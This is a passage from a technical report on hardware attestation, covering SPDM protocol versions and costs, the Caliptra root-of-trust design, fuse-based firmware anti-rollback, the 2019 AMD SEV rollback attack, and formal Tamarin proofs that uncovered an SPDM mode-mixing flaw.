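| Debug mode | Off | Off |
| Firmware hash | Matches the current release | Matches no accepted release |
| SVN | 5 | 4 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Card B's report is authentic and accurate, so a verifier that stopped after the cryptographic checks would accept it. Passing attestation therefore means little unless the verifier also specifies which firmware it accepts.

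### Published versions and shipping products

DMTF has expanded SPDM considerably since the first release:

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | October 2019 | First release |
| 1.1 | July 2020 | Encrypted sessions, authentication of the requester, manifests |
| 1.2 | November 2021 | Alias certificates, the signature prefix, reports of debug state and operating mode |
| 1.3 | April 2023 | Multiple keys, running hashes with logs, notifications of events such as changed measurements |
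| 1.4 | May 2025 | Post-quantum algorithms, commands for managing certificate slots |

Version 1.4 supports three post-quantum algorithms, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing session keys. The new keys can be much larger. A private key for the strongest version of ML-DSA has 39,168 bits, about a hundred times as many as a key for the common elliptic curve P-384. Certificates are also larger, and the certificate messages now have optional 32-bit length fields for chains that exceed the old limit of about 64 kilobytes.

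The new version does not support hybrid algorithms, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. A device that signs with ML-DSA therefore relies on ML-DSA alone.

ISO/IEC published the international edition of SPDM, ISO/IEC 25706, in February 2026. It uses SPDM 1.3.1 and three companion documents on transport and encrypted messages, so a product can conform to it without supporting any post-quantum algorithms.

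Shipping hardware may be further behind. NVIDIA's network card documentation, last updated in December 2025, describes SPDM 1.1, from 2020. It lists eight requests: the seven in the walkthrough above and RESPOND_IF_READY, which lets the requester ask again for an answer the card could not prepare in time. The card uses SHA-384 and P-384 and can sign its measurements.

These commands are enough for the basic attestation, but the list contains no session commands, so a card limited to it could not receive PCIe link keys through SPDM. Version 1.1 also predates the signature prefix and the standard report of debug state. NVIDIA wrote the document about its own product, so it is good evidence of what NVIDIA supports but does not show how the cards behave under test.

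### Measured cost

Most published performance figures for SPDM come from devices emulated in software. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, built an emulated random number generator and an emulated disk that used SPDM 1.1, and ran both on a desktop with an Intel i7 processor.

Each message was timed over 100 runs. On the requester's side, fetching and verifying the certificates took 17.4 milliseconds, and retrieving all five measurements with a signature took 7.9. Setting up session keys took 13.5 milliseconds with certificates and 1.0 with a pre-shared key.

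Setting up SPDM on the disk increased the computer's start time by about 66 milliseconds, from 3.48 to 3.55 seconds. Alves and colleagues timed only 15 starts, with a reported standard deviation of about one second, far larger than the difference. The message timings are better evidence, and they also suggest a delay of tens of milliseconds. At 66 milliseconds each, checking fifty components in turn would take a little over three seconds. A real BMC could take much longer, because its processor and management bus are usually far slower than the hardware in a desktop computer.

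Encrypting all the disk's traffic cost much more for some kinds of work:

| Disk workload | Without SPDM | With SPDM |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential reading | 2.0 GB per second | 28 MB per second |
| Sequential writing | 115 MB per second | 23 MB per second |
| Random reading | 20,200 operations per second | 5,060 operations per second |
| Mixed random reading and writing (reads only) | 23.2 operations per second | 22.9 operations per second |

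Encryption was the bottleneck in the sequential tests, but it made no measurable difference in the mixed test because the disk was so slow. The emulated disk encrypted everything in software, whereas PCIe link encryption uses dedicated circuits, so these figures do not predict the speed of an encrypted GPU link. They suggest, however, that sending bulk data through software-encrypted SPDM sessions is impractical.

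In *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, De Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026) moved the check earlier in the boot. UEFI is the firmware that prepares a computer before the operating system starts. Their modified UEFI authenticates each PCIe and USB device during start-up, requires the device to authenticate the firmware in return, and refuses to initialise any device that fails.

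Researchers started an emulated machine 10,000 times with SPDM and 10,000 times without it. After they removed outliers, the average number of processor instructions was 13% higher with SPDM, up from 10.2 to 11.5 billion, and the average number of processor cycles was 8% higher. Cycle counts varied widely between runs, so the instruction count is more reliable. Neither count includes the delays of real devices and buses.

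In the passing test, every device authenticated and Linux started. For the failing test, de Freitas and colleagues altered the certificate that the firmware expected. All the emulated devices shared one certificate, so the firmware rejected all of them, including the disk with the operating system, and the computer could not start. A mistake in the verifier's records could also prevent a working server from starting.

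The prototype shows that firmware can block a device with the wrong certificate before the operating system loads. Because every device used the same certificate, the test could not show whether the firmware would detect one approved device being swapped for another. The failing case also did not involve altered device firmware. The protection ends when UEFI hands control to Linux, which can then initialise a device that the firmware blocked.

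De Freitas and colleagues write that no SPDM hardware is commercially available, which conflicts with NVIDIA's documentation. Neither they nor Alves and colleagues tested a physical device, so both groups' results are best read as early estimates of the protocol's overhead.

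## The design of the Caliptra root of trust

SPDM specifies what a device signs, but the chip maker decides where the signing key is kept and which code can use it. Caliptra is a small, separate computer that holds the key inside a larger host chip, such as a GPU, a main processor or a drive controller. The host's software can request a signature from Caliptra but cannot read its keys.

### Inside the block

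Caliptra has its own RISC-V processor, code in read-only memory, dedicated cryptographic circuits, and a key vault that software cannot read. When firmware needs a signature, it specifies a vault slot, and the signing circuit reads the key directly from it.

Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, a Microsoft presentation, gives the number of logic gates in each part:

| Part | Gates | Work |
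|---|---|---|
| Adams Bridge | 521,368 | Post-quantum cryptography |
| Elliptic-curve engine | 270,156 | Conventional signatures |
| Control unit processor | 131,826 | Runs firmware specific to the host chip |
| Caliptra's main processor | 117,796 | Runs Caliptra's own code |
| Interfaces to the host chip | 116,899 | Carry commands and data |
| Key vault | 84,576 | Stores keys |
| HMAC engine | 73,264 | Derives secrets |
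| Other parts | About 324,000 | Random numbers, hashing, fuse control and other tasks |
| Total | 1,640,145 | |

The specification for version 2.0 gives Caliptra's area as about a quarter of a square millimetre, of which the cryptographic circuits take up about 62% (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). It also states that Caliptra boots and generates its certificate chain in under 200 milliseconds, and that the processor then waits for requests. These are the designers' own figures.

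Caliptra receives requests through a mailbox, a 128-kilobyte buffer that it shares with the host. The hardware lets only one part of the host use the mailbox at a time and identifies that part.

### From reset to the first signature

Chip makers can build Caliptra into a chip in two ways. In passive mode, the simpler of the two, the host chip controls the boot:

1. Power-on starts the host chip's fixed code and Caliptra's fixed code.
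2. Caliptra's hardware reads a scrambled seed from fuses, which are tiny one-time switches in the chip. It unscrambles the seed to get the UDS, derives the first secrets and erases the UDS.
3. Caliptra's fixed code derives the identity keys and signals that it is ready for firmware.
4. The host places Caliptra's firmware in the mailbox. Caliptra verifies the signatures of the chip maker and the owner, checks the version number against the fuses, hashes the firmware and starts it.
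5. The host loads its own firmware in stages. Each stage hashes the next one and sends the result to Caliptra before starting it.
6. When an SPDM request arrives, software on the host passes the data to Caliptra for signing.

An owner can store a hash of its public key in the fuses, and Caliptra then runs only firmware that the owner has signed. Without the hash, Caliptra accepts any owner's key but records it in a certificate, where a verifier can check it.

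Some hosts load code before Caliptra's firmware is running. Caliptra's fixed code can store up to eight measurements during this period. If there are more than eight to report, CHIPS Alliance requires the host to disable attestation until the next full restart, because the record would be incomplete.

### The key hierarchy

Caliptra derives its keys by the DICE method, with an extra layer for the owner:

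| Key | What it depends on | Signer of its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer identity (IDevID) | UDS | Manufacturer |
| Owner identity (LDevID) | UDS and the owner's random fuse values | IDevID key |
| First alias key (AliasFMC) | The previous secret, the first firmware, the debug state and the owner's signing key | LDevID key |
| Second alias key (AliasRT) | The previous secret and the main firmware | AliasFMC key |
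| Attestation key | The previous secret and the measurements that Caliptra has stored | AliasRT key |

As in Google's profile, the device identity key (IDevID) does not depend on any firmware. Opening Caliptra for debugging clears the key vault and replaces the UDS with a publicly known value. A chip in that state cannot produce signatures that chain to the manufacturer.

The key that unscrambles the UDS seed can be unique to each chip or the same in every chip of one design. CHIPS Alliance prefers a unique key. It expects any secret built into the circuit design to lose all its value within "a number of quarters", because an attacker can buy one chip and destroy it to extract the secret. In a chip with a shared key, the secrecy of the UDS eventually depends on how hard the fuses are to read.

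The owner identity protects against someone who stole the UDS before delivery only if the owner enrols the chip carefully, because the thief can also use the IDevID key to certify a false owner identity. CHIPS Alliance therefore advises owners not to rely on the IDevID signature alone and to make enrolment resistant to remote impostors. The fuses have room for only two 16-byte owner values, so a second-hand buyer may find both already in use.

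Caliptra also keeps a history of its own firmware since the last full restart, stored as a running hash that the current firmware can extend but not rewind. This history matters because Caliptra can update its firmware while the host keeps running. Suppose one device goes from version A to B to C, another goes directly from A to C, and B is later found to have a serious flaw. Both devices now report version C, but the hash lets a verifier identify the one that ran B. Malicious code in B could not erase that evidence, though it could have changed the measurements of other parts of the chip that Caliptra was storing in ordinary memory.

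### The loader problem

In passive mode, the host chip delivers Caliptra's firmware and measures its own. Microsoft engaged the security firm NCC Group to audit the code, and the firm's consultants objected to this arrangement in *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023).

Caliptra verifies the signatures on its firmware, so a malicious loader cannot simply give it an altered version. However, the loader is already running when Caliptra checks them, and Caliptra cannot measure the loader. Kisliakov and colleagues concluded that the true root of the measurements is the part of the host that loads Caliptra's firmware.

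An attacker who controls a GPU's loader could start malicious firmware and send Caliptra the hash of the official release. Caliptra would store that hash and sign it. The verifier would receive a genuine certificate chain, a valid signature and a measurement that matches the reference value.

Kisliakov and colleagues recommended that Caliptra load its own firmware from flash memory. Version 2.0 took a different approach, called subsystem mode. It adds a second processor, the manufacturer control unit, which runs firmware specific to the host chip. The boot then works as follows:

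1. The BMC, or a similar part of the server, sends Caliptra's firmware over a management bus. Caliptra's fixed code verifies and starts it.
2. The BMC sends a signed manifest that lists the hashes of the host chip's approved firmware.
3. The BMC sends the control unit's firmware. Caliptra writes it to memory that the control unit cannot yet access, then hashes it and compares the result with the manifest.
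4. If the hashes match, Caliptra allows the control unit to start.
5. The control unit fetches the remaining firmware and submits each image to Caliptra for approval.

| Task | Passive mode | Subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering Caliptra's firmware | Host chip | BMC or similar part |
| Measuring the first firmware outside Caliptra | Host chip | Caliptra |
| Deciding whether that firmware may start | Host chip | Caliptra |
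| Recovering from damaged firmware | A separate system, such as a security chip on the board | Caliptra subsystem |
| Generating random numbers | Caliptra or the host chip | Caliptra |

Subsystem mode largely solves the problem for the control unit's main firmware, because Caliptra measures that firmware before it runs. The host is still in the trusted computing base, however, because the control unit's fixed code remains part of the root of trust. That code starts before Caliptra's firmware arrives, sets some of Caliptra's fuse values and reports its own early configuration.

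Protecting the rest of the host's firmware depends on circuits outside Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance requires the host to prevent an image from running until Caliptra approves it, but lets each chip maker design the mechanism. Unless the host's circuits prevented it, an attacker who exploited a bug in the control unit's firmware could make the unit submit a clean image for hashing and load a different one.

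Passive mode is still available in version 2.x, so a buyer cannot tell from a product description that mentions only "Caliptra 2.x" whether Caliptra or the host measures the firmware.

### Caliptra inside the chip compared with a separate chip

An interposer can defeat a separate security chip because that chip and the main processor often read the firmware from the same flash memory at different times. The interposer supplies the official image when the chip checks the firmware and an altered one when the processor boots.

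With Caliptra, the measurement can cover the copy of the firmware already inside the host chip. The measurement and the signing key stay within the chip's package, so an attacker cannot intercept them on the board or replace only the security chip.

This advantage applies to detecting altered firmware. Someone with physical access can still block updates and repairs, for example by cutting a connection, and CHIPS Alliance accepts that no placement of the security block prevents this.

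CHIPS Alliance makes a similar argument about side channels, which are physical traces of a calculation, such as changes in power use. It says Caliptra is such a tiny part of a large chip that activity elsewhere on the chip hides these traces from all but very well-equipped attackers. This is plausible for a GPU but less convincing for the power supplies, memory modules and programmable logic that version 2.0 added to the list of intended devices, because their chips may be much smaller and less active.

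### The published threat model

CHIPS Alliance lists the attackers and tools that the design takes into account:

| Attack | Position in the threat model |
|---|---|
| Misuse of any software or debug interface | In scope |
| Disturbing the chip with electrical or electromagnetic pulses | In scope |
| Measuring power use, timing, radiation or sound | In scope |
| Heating or cooling the chip, even with liquid nitrogen | In scope |
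| Removing the package lid to probe the chip | Out of scope |
| Theft of secrets in the factory | Out of scope |
| False measurements from the host chip | Listed, with no countermeasure |

Caliptra is designed to protect its most valuable secrets even if an attacker controls all the changeable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own firmware. The key vault exists largely for this case. Protection against physical attacks is less certain, because CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends countermeasures against electrical pulses and power measurement but does not require them.

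CHIPS Alliance is not entirely consistent in excluding attacks that open the package. Its list of threats includes an expert who reads the fuses under a microscope, and it tells chip makers to shield the fuses. It wants any such attack to ruin the chip, so that the attacker would have to put the stolen identity into a counterfeit chip and get that into the supply chain. But it leaves physical design to the chip maker, and a certificate does not show how well the maker shielded the fuses.

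Factory security is also the chip maker's responsibility. CHIPS Alliance suggests that makers ask whether their equipment could load the same secret into several chips or leak the key that unscrambles it. In version 1.0, an attacker between the chip and the certificate issuer could submit their own key and receive a genuine certificate for it. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the certificate request, but this does not help if the factory leaks the UDS.

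The entry on false measurements describes two attacks. An attacker can alter measurements on their way to Caliptra, or the host chip can send false ones. The countermeasures cell for this entry is the only blank one in the table. The current specification therefore lists the problem that Kisliakov and colleagues identified but offers no general solution.

### Version 2.1 and its post-quantum engine

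CHIPS Alliance gave this schedule in a 2025 presentation:

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Identity, measurement and attestation |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Bug fixes and faster signature checks |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | Subsystem mode and post-quantum signatures |
| 2.1 | September 2025 | Post-quantum key exchange and protection of storage keys |

The hardware code for version 2.1 came out in October 2025, according to ABI Research. It includes Adams Bridge 2.0, an open-source engine from Microsoft for ML-DSA-87 signatures and ML-KEM-1024 key exchange. In Kelly's count, Adams Bridge uses almost a third of the gates, nearly twice as many as the elliptic-curve engine.

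An ML-DSA-87 public key is 2,592 bytes and a signature is 4,627 bytes, whereas a P-384 public key and signature are 96 bytes each. Caliptra's design uses both algorithms for its certificates. Firmware images combine a P-384 signature with a post-quantum one, either ML-DSA or an older hash-based method called LMS. SPDM 1.4 lacks this hybrid protection.

The storage feature, OCP L.O.C.K., keeps the keys that encrypt a drive's contents out of the drive's firmware. CHIPS Alliance names staff from Samsung, Solidigm, Kioxia and Micron among the contributors, which shows interest from drive makers but does not commit them to a product.

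The version 2.1 specification is unfinished. It still contains reminders to its editors, including one to update the fuse table for version 2.0 and subsystem mode.

### Control by the four founders

Anyone can contribute to Caliptra after signing a licence agreement, and anyone can build it into a chip. But a committee of the four founders, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, makes major technical decisions by a three-quarters vote. If each company has one vote, any two can block a change.

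The committee also controls the Caliptra trademark. To use it for a chip in subsystem mode, a maker must adopt the main hardware blocks without changes. The open licence allows modified versions, so the trademark gives a buyer some assurance that the circuits match the public design. It does not cover the host chip's circuits, which part of the boot still depends on.

### Announced and shipping products

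The best-documented product is the AST2700, a BMC from the Taiwanese company ASPEED. ASPEED Technology (2024) announced that customers had received samples early that year and that it expected mass production in 2025. ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, later photographed the chip on a server management board and listed Caliptra among its features. In January 2026, QEMU, an open-source hardware emulator, gained code to boot two revisions of the AST2700 from a Caliptra manifest, which is further evidence that the chip includes Caliptra.

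The photograph shows that the chip exists, but the claim about its contents comes from ASPEED. The Caliptra version is also uncertain. Industry USA's *ASPEED and Cupola360 Showcase Integrated Data Center Management* (2026) includes a company statement that the AST2700 and three newer chips had "fully adopted" Caliptra 2.x. The first AST2700 samples predate version 2.0 by about a year, so an early chip may contain something different.

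Other claims rest on announcements. Axiado, which makes control chips for servers, offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its product family. The specification for version 2.0 describes Caliptra as a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning the companies have promised to include it in a future generation. NVIDIA is not on that list, although it helped found the project.

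Microsoft describes Caliptra as part of its hardware security but does not name any chip in service that contains it. AMD's Venice server processors have post-quantum cryptography in their root of trust, according to ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*. This would be consistent with Caliptra 2.x, but AMD could also have built it another way. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* gives a target of the end of 2026 for the 256-core model and 2027 for the full range. On this evidence, a buyer in late 2026 is more likely to find Caliptra in a server's BMC than in its GPUs.

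## Version numbers and fuses against firmware rollback

Secure boot on its own accepts any validly signed image, including an old release with a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. In a rollback attack, the attacker installs a copy of such a release to exploit the flaw. The release is already signed, so the attacker doesn't need a signing key. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* assumes that the attacker controls how firmware reaches the chip, for example through the flash memory, the recovery interface or a network boot server.

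### Release numbers and security version numbers

A release number goes up with every release. A security version number (SVN) goes up only when the manufacturer decides that earlier releases have become unsafe to run. An imaginary network card might have this history:

| Release | Main change | SVN |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | First release | 4 |
| 2.1 | New features | 4 |
| 2.2 | Fix for a serious flaw | 5 |
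| 2.3 | Faster start-up | 5 |

If release 2.3 causes trouble, the owner can go back to 2.2 without bringing back the flaw in 2.0 and 2.1. A card that requires an SVN of at least 5 accepts 2.2 but rejects those two earlier releases. A rule based on release numbers would have to either block the harmless downgrade too or list every bad release.

Caliptra's firmware images have separate four-byte fields for the version number and the security version number (SVN). The manufacturer decides when to raise the SVN. If it fixes a flaw without raising the SVN, an SVN check will not keep the flawed release out.

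### Minimum versions in one-time fuses

In the strict defence, the chip itself refuses old firmware. Caliptra's fixed code compares the image's security version number (SVN) with a minimum stored in the chip's fuses, and refuses any image with a lower SVN, even if its signature is valid. The signatures also cover the SVN, so an attacker cannot edit the number in an old image.

A fuse starts at 0, and the chip can change it to 1 but never back. The SVN fields therefore count burned fuses, so three burned fuses mean a minimum of 3. Ordinary binary numbers would not work because going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) would require changing a burned fuse back to 0. Counting also makes a power cut harmless, because a half-finished burn cannot lower the minimum and the chip tries again at the next start.

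For example, Caliptra's field for its own firmware has 128 fuses. Suppose that seven have burned, which leaves 121 possible raises of one step each. The table shows what happens when somebody offers the chip three validly signed images in turn:

| SVN of the image | Result | Minimum afterwards | Raises left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Refused | 7 | 121 |
| 7 | Starts | 7 | 121 |
| 10 | Starts | 10 | 118 |

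After the last step, the chip will also refuse the image with SVN 7 that it accepted a moment earlier.

According to the overview of the anti-rollback specification, a release can have an SVN of 10 and a minimum of 7, so that the owner can still return to versions 7 to 9 and commit to a higher minimum later. But the detailed rules allow this only for the host chip's individual firmware components. For Caliptra's own firmware and the manifest of approved host firmware, the minimum rises to the image's SVN as soon as Caliptra has authenticated the image. An operator who wants a trial period for these has to ask the manufacturer for a test release with the old SVN.

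### Caliptra's fuse fields

In subsystem mode, the design has these fields:

| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime SVN | 128 bits | Minimum for Caliptra's own firmware |
| SoC manifest SVN | 128 bits | Minimum for the manifest of host firmware and for the control unit's firmware |
| SoC manifest maximum SVN | 32 bits | Highest SVN that a manifest may have |
| Component manifest minimum | 32 bits | Minimum for a separate list of component SVNs |
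| Component minimums | 32 bits each, optional | Minimum for one component or a group |
| First-firmware SVN | 32 bits | None at present |
| Anti-rollback disable | 1 bit | Turns off all these checks |

An earlier CHIPS Alliance specification of Caliptra's fixed code set separate minimum version numbers for the first firmware and the main firmware. Caliptra 2.0 deprecated the first-firmware field, and the 2.1 specification of the fixed code lists a single 128-bit field. The field for the manifest's maximum version number is 8 bits wide in CHIPS Alliance's main specification but 32 bits wide in the anti-rollback specification.

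The minimum version in each component field can be raised far fewer times than the field's size suggests. CHIPS Alliance recommends three fuses for each step because a fuse may fail to burn properly, and the chip treats the step as burned if any of the three reads as 1. A 32-bit field can therefore record a minimum version of at most 10, and the example configuration allows only 8.

Component checks are also weaker. The control unit's changeable firmware performs them when it loads each image, so an attacker who has exploited that firmware could skip them. The unit also does not check a component that has no assigned fuse field. If the control unit's firmware image lacks the list of component SVNs, the unit checks none of the components individually. An attacker could therefore look for an older signed image from before the manufacturer added the list, and only the minimum for the whole manifest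 could block it.

### Version numbers in signed reports

A gentler approach is to let the device start old firmware, report the SVN, and leave the decision to the verifier. DICE and SPDM both have fields for this:

| Standard | Release number | SVN |
|---|---|---|
| DICE TCB info | "version", a text string | "svn", an integer |
| SPDM measurements | Type 6, in any format | Type 7, preferably an eight-byte integer |

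With an SVN, the owner can write one rule, such as "at least 5", instead of keeping a list of acceptable hashes for each product. The rule also has to cover devices that report no SVN, since neither the Trusted Computing Group nor DMTF requires one.

A security version number (SVN) is harder to falsify in a DICE certificate than in an SPDM measurement. In a DICE chain, each layer writes the certificate for the next one, so flawed firmware cannot change the SVN in its own certificate. An SPDM measurement passes through the software that answers the request, so an attacker who exploits an old release of that software may be able to report a higher SVN.

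Caliptra puts both the minimum SVN in the fuses and the SVN of the running firmware in the certificate for its first alias key. A chip that reports firmware at SVN 10 and a minimum of 7 is up to date, but somebody could still restart it with firmware at SVN 7. If both numbers are 10, the chip should refuse that older firmware even when no verifier is checking it.

### When the owner is the adversary

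Most of these designs assume that the owner wants the newest firmware and an intruder does not. That assumption fails if the owner wants to run an older, flawed release while an outside party, such as a cloud customer or a regulator, relies on the chip's report.

| | Minimum in fuses | Refusal by a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on old firmware | It does not start | It runs without approval |
| Needs a connection to the outside party | No | Yes |
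| Takes effect | When the chip burns the fuse | When the verifier changes its rule |
| Can be undone | No | Yes |
| Simplest way round it | Never install the newer release | Run the chip without asking for approval |

A verifier that the owner controls cannot stop the owner from running old firmware. An outside verifier can only withhold something the owner needs, such as a customer's data or a decryption key, so an owner who needs nothing from it can keep running the old firmware.

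The fuse does not have this weakness, but it depends on the owner's cooperation earlier. In subsystem mode, Caliptra raises a minimum version number only after it receives a signed image that specifies a higher one, so a hostile owner can keep the old minimum by not installing that image.

The two methods work best together. The outside party can demand a report showing that the minimum has reached 7 before it supplies anything. From then on the chip enforces that minimum by itself, even offline. The outside party has to repeat this check each time the manufacturer raises the SVN.

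One remaining weakness is the fuse that disables anti-rollback. CHIPS Alliance provides it for manufacturers who handle rollback elsewhere on the board, and the main specification lets them burn it in the factory or in the field. The anti-rollback specification says that nobody should burn it on production devices, but only recommends that the fixed code enforce this. Caliptra includes the fuse's state in a hash in the first alias key's certificate, so a careful verifier would notice the change.

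The other weakness is physical access. Disturbing the chip electrically while it reads the version fuses might make an old image pass the check, and an owner can work on the chip on a bench for as long as the attack takes. Protection against this and similar attacks depends on the chip maker.

All of this evidence is about the design. A buyer can test the basic rollback check on a real product at little cost by updating the firmware and then trying to install an older signed image.

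### Keys bound to a version

A chip can also let old firmware run but withhold the newer firmware's secrets from it. Google's optional second CDI, which keeps stored data readable across updates, does not provide this protection, because an old, flawed release receives the same secret as its replacement.

Caliptra instead uses what CHIPS Alliance calls a key ladder, with one key for each SVN. Caliptra's fixed code starts from the secret behind the owner identity key and applies a one-way function F repeatedly. If the highest possible SVN is 128, and Kₛ is the key for SVN s, then:

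K₁₂₈ = F(owner identity secret, debug and lifecycle state)

Kₛ₋₁ = F(Kₛ)

The fixed code applies the second step 128 − s times and gives the firmware only the result. Firmware at SVN 7 receives K₇ after 121 steps. It can apply F twice more to get K₅ and read data that an older release encrypted. Firmware at SVN 5 receives K₅ and would have to invert F to get K₇.

The ladder uses the SVN of the running firmware, not the fuse minimum that the boot check relies on, so it protects new secrets even if nobody has raised that minimum. However, data already encrypted under K₅ stays readable to the flawed release until the new firmware re-encrypts it under K₇ and destroys every old copy.

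The ladder also handles updates without a full restart. The fixed code records the lowest SVN that has run since the last full restart and supplies the key for that version. If a chip goes from SVN 7 to 5 and back to 7, the current firmware gets K₅. Only a full restart brings K₇ back, so any malicious code that the flawed release left in memory cannot get the newer key.

### The 2019 attack on AMD's encrypted virtual machines

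AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) is meant to protect a virtual machine from the cloud company that owns and runs the server. It encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the company cannot read it. A security processor inside the main chip signs a report that lets the customer check that the protection is on.

In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) defeated this check on Naples, AMD's first generation of Epyc server processors. They used flaws in the security processor's firmware to extract keys unique to the chip. AMD had already fixed those flaws, but the processors still accepted the earlier firmware. A dishonest cloud company could install it, extract the keys and forge the evidence that customers relied on.

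The key that identified the chip was the same under every firmware release, so someone who extracted it from an old release could sign a report listing the newest one. Requiring the current version number would therefore not have helped. Buhren and colleagues concluded that software alone could not fix the problem on those processors.

AMD's later design, SEV-SNP, binds the signing key to the firmware version. The chip derives a "versioned chip endorsement key" from its own secret and the SVNs of several firmware components, and AMD certifies the key for that chip and that combination of versions. If an attacker rolls the firmware back and extracts a key, the key's certificate lists the old versions. The customer can then reject the key if they have set a minimum version.

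Caliptra resists the same attack in a similar way, because an old release could expose only its own alias keys, not its successor's alias keys or the device identity key.

### The cost of an irreversible minimum

Cloud operators regularly have to return to an earlier release when a new one fails in service. CHIPS Alliance calls support for this critical for the largest operators and expects them to raise the minimum allowed version sparingly. The NIST guidelines also allow for authorised rollback, since they require protection against unauthorised returns to a flawed release.

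If a faulty release raises the minimum, the owner cannot go back to the last working release. The manufacturer has to produce a new one with an SVN at least as high as the new minimum, and the affected machines may be out of service until it does. A recovery image in flash memory or on the BMC also becomes unusable once the minimum exceeds its SVN, so operators need to replace recovery images before raising the minimum.

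Raising the minimum also changes Caliptra's alias keys, even if the firmware stays the same, because Caliptra derives them partly from the value in the fuses. An owner who has certified an alias key directly would have to certify its replacement.

A fuse field can record only a limited number of increases to the minimum version. Caliptra requires its own fields to support minimum versions up to at least 64, which should be enough for the life of most chips, but a component field with eight steps might not be. Once a field is full, the chip still enforces the highest minimum but can't block releases whose flaws are found later. To save fuses, a chip maker can use one field for several components that it always updates together.

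Anyone who can raise the minimum SVN can also disable a chip by setting it higher than the SVN of every existing release. The anti-rollback specification therefore allows only the control unit's fixed code to burn the SVN fuses, and only in response to a signed image, so malicious firmware that is already running cannot burn them. The main specification is less strict and lets the control unit's changeable firmware program fuses in the field. In passive mode, the chip maker designs the whole authorisation procedure, so a buyer has to ask how it works.

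For Caliptra's own firmware, the manufacturer and the owner both sign the image that sets the new minimum version. If the owner has stored a hash of its key in the fuses, the manufacturer cannot raise that minimum alone. Without the hash, the manufacturer or an intruder could sign in the owner's place with their own key. A later buyer of the chip cannot undo earlier increases, because a change of owner does not reset the fuses.

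## Mathematical proofs about SPDM and DICE

Researchers have proved security properties of SPDM's messages and of one DICE program. Those working on SPDM also found a critical flaw that earlier proofs about the separate parts of the protocol had not revealed.

### How a symbolic proof works

The SPDM researchers used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a model of a protocol. The model treats cryptography as perfect, so nobody can forge a signature or decrypt a message without the right key. The attacker can read, block, change or invent any message on the network. The user writes a rule for each step a participant can take, such as "a device that has received a challenge may send a signature", and states the property to check. Tamarin then tries to prove the property for any number of devices and simultaneous sessions, or to find a sequence of messages that breaks it. Sometimes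 it does neither, and the user has to guide it with intermediate results called helper lemmas.

Tamarin has a good record of analyzing large protocols. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) lists 5G authentication, the web encryption standard TLS 1.3 and the payment card standard EMV as examples. *PRA-TLS* (2026) applies Tamarin to another attestation protocol.

### Separate proofs for each mode

The first formal analysis of SPDM came from Cremers, Dax and Naska (2023), in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*. Until then, the only public security analysis was a three-page threat model in DMTF's white paper. The researchers spent six to seven person-months turning almost 200 pages of specification, for version 1.2.1, into rules. The whole protocol was too large for Tamarin, so they divided it into four models:

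| Model | Properties proved |
|---|---|
| Attestation without a session | Authentication of the device, authentication of its measurements |
| Session with certificates | Authentication of the device, mutual authentication, secrecy of the session secret |
| Session with public keys loaded in advance | Mutual authentication, secrecy of the session secret, forward secrecy |
| Session with a pre-shared key | Mutual authentication, secrecy of the session secret |

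Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current session key cannot work out earlier ones. Proving this required a simplified model in which each step could happen only once per session.

For attestation, the most important result is the one about measurements. In simplified notation, with pk for the device's public key and s for a signed measurement response, it is:

Accept(pk, s) at time i ∧ Honest(pk) ⇒ Send(pk, s) at some time t < i

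If a requester accepts a signed response under an honestly generated key, the device with that key had already sent that response. An attacker on the bus therefore cannot alter or forge a signed measurement. The proof does not require the requester to complete a challenge first, although DMTF recommends that order.

However, Cremers and colleagues point out that SPDM authenticates keys rather than devices. A relay attack is consistent with the formula because the genuine device does send the response, but from somewhere else.

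They also found that pre-shared-key mode can be vulnerable to replay because the device's nonce is optional. Without the nonce, an attacker can replay an old opening message and the device may treat it as new. DMTF acknowledges this in the specification, which requires the nonce from any device that can generate one but allows simpler devices to omit it.

The main gap in the 2023 analysis was that its four separate models could not reveal an attack that starts in one mode and finishes in another. The researchers acknowledged this and thought that existing methods could not produce a proof of the complete protocol.

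### An attack that combined two safe modes

The same researchers later combined all the modes in one model. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) describes this model, which has 71 rules, compared with 41 in the largest earlier model. The researchers checked 42 lemmas: 13 for the main security properties, 14 helper lemmas, and 15 to confirm that the model could complete normal runs of the protocol.

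While they were trying to prove mutual authentication, Tamarin produced an attack on pre-shared-key mode. It exploits a difference in what the last message of the handshake proves:

| | Certificate mode | Pre-shared-key mode |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the handshake keys | Temporary keys from both sides | The pre-shared key |
| What a correct final message proves | The sender took part in this exchange | The sender knows the pre-shared key |
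| Identity of the requester | Unknown, unless the device asks for a certificate | Established |

Both designs are sound on their own. The attack mixes them:

1. The attacker opens a session in certificate mode. The device does not ask who the attacker is, and the two sides compute shared handshake keys, as the protocol intends.
2. The attacker ends the handshake with the final message of pre-shared-key mode, protected with those keys.
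3. The device checks the message against the keys it stored in step 1. The check succeeds, so the device treats the attacker as someone who knows the pre-shared key.

The attacker needs no secret key or certificate. The victim is the device, so a counterfeit part could not use this attack to pass attestation. But the attacker gets a session with all the privileges the device gives an authenticated requester, which on some devices might include installing certificates.

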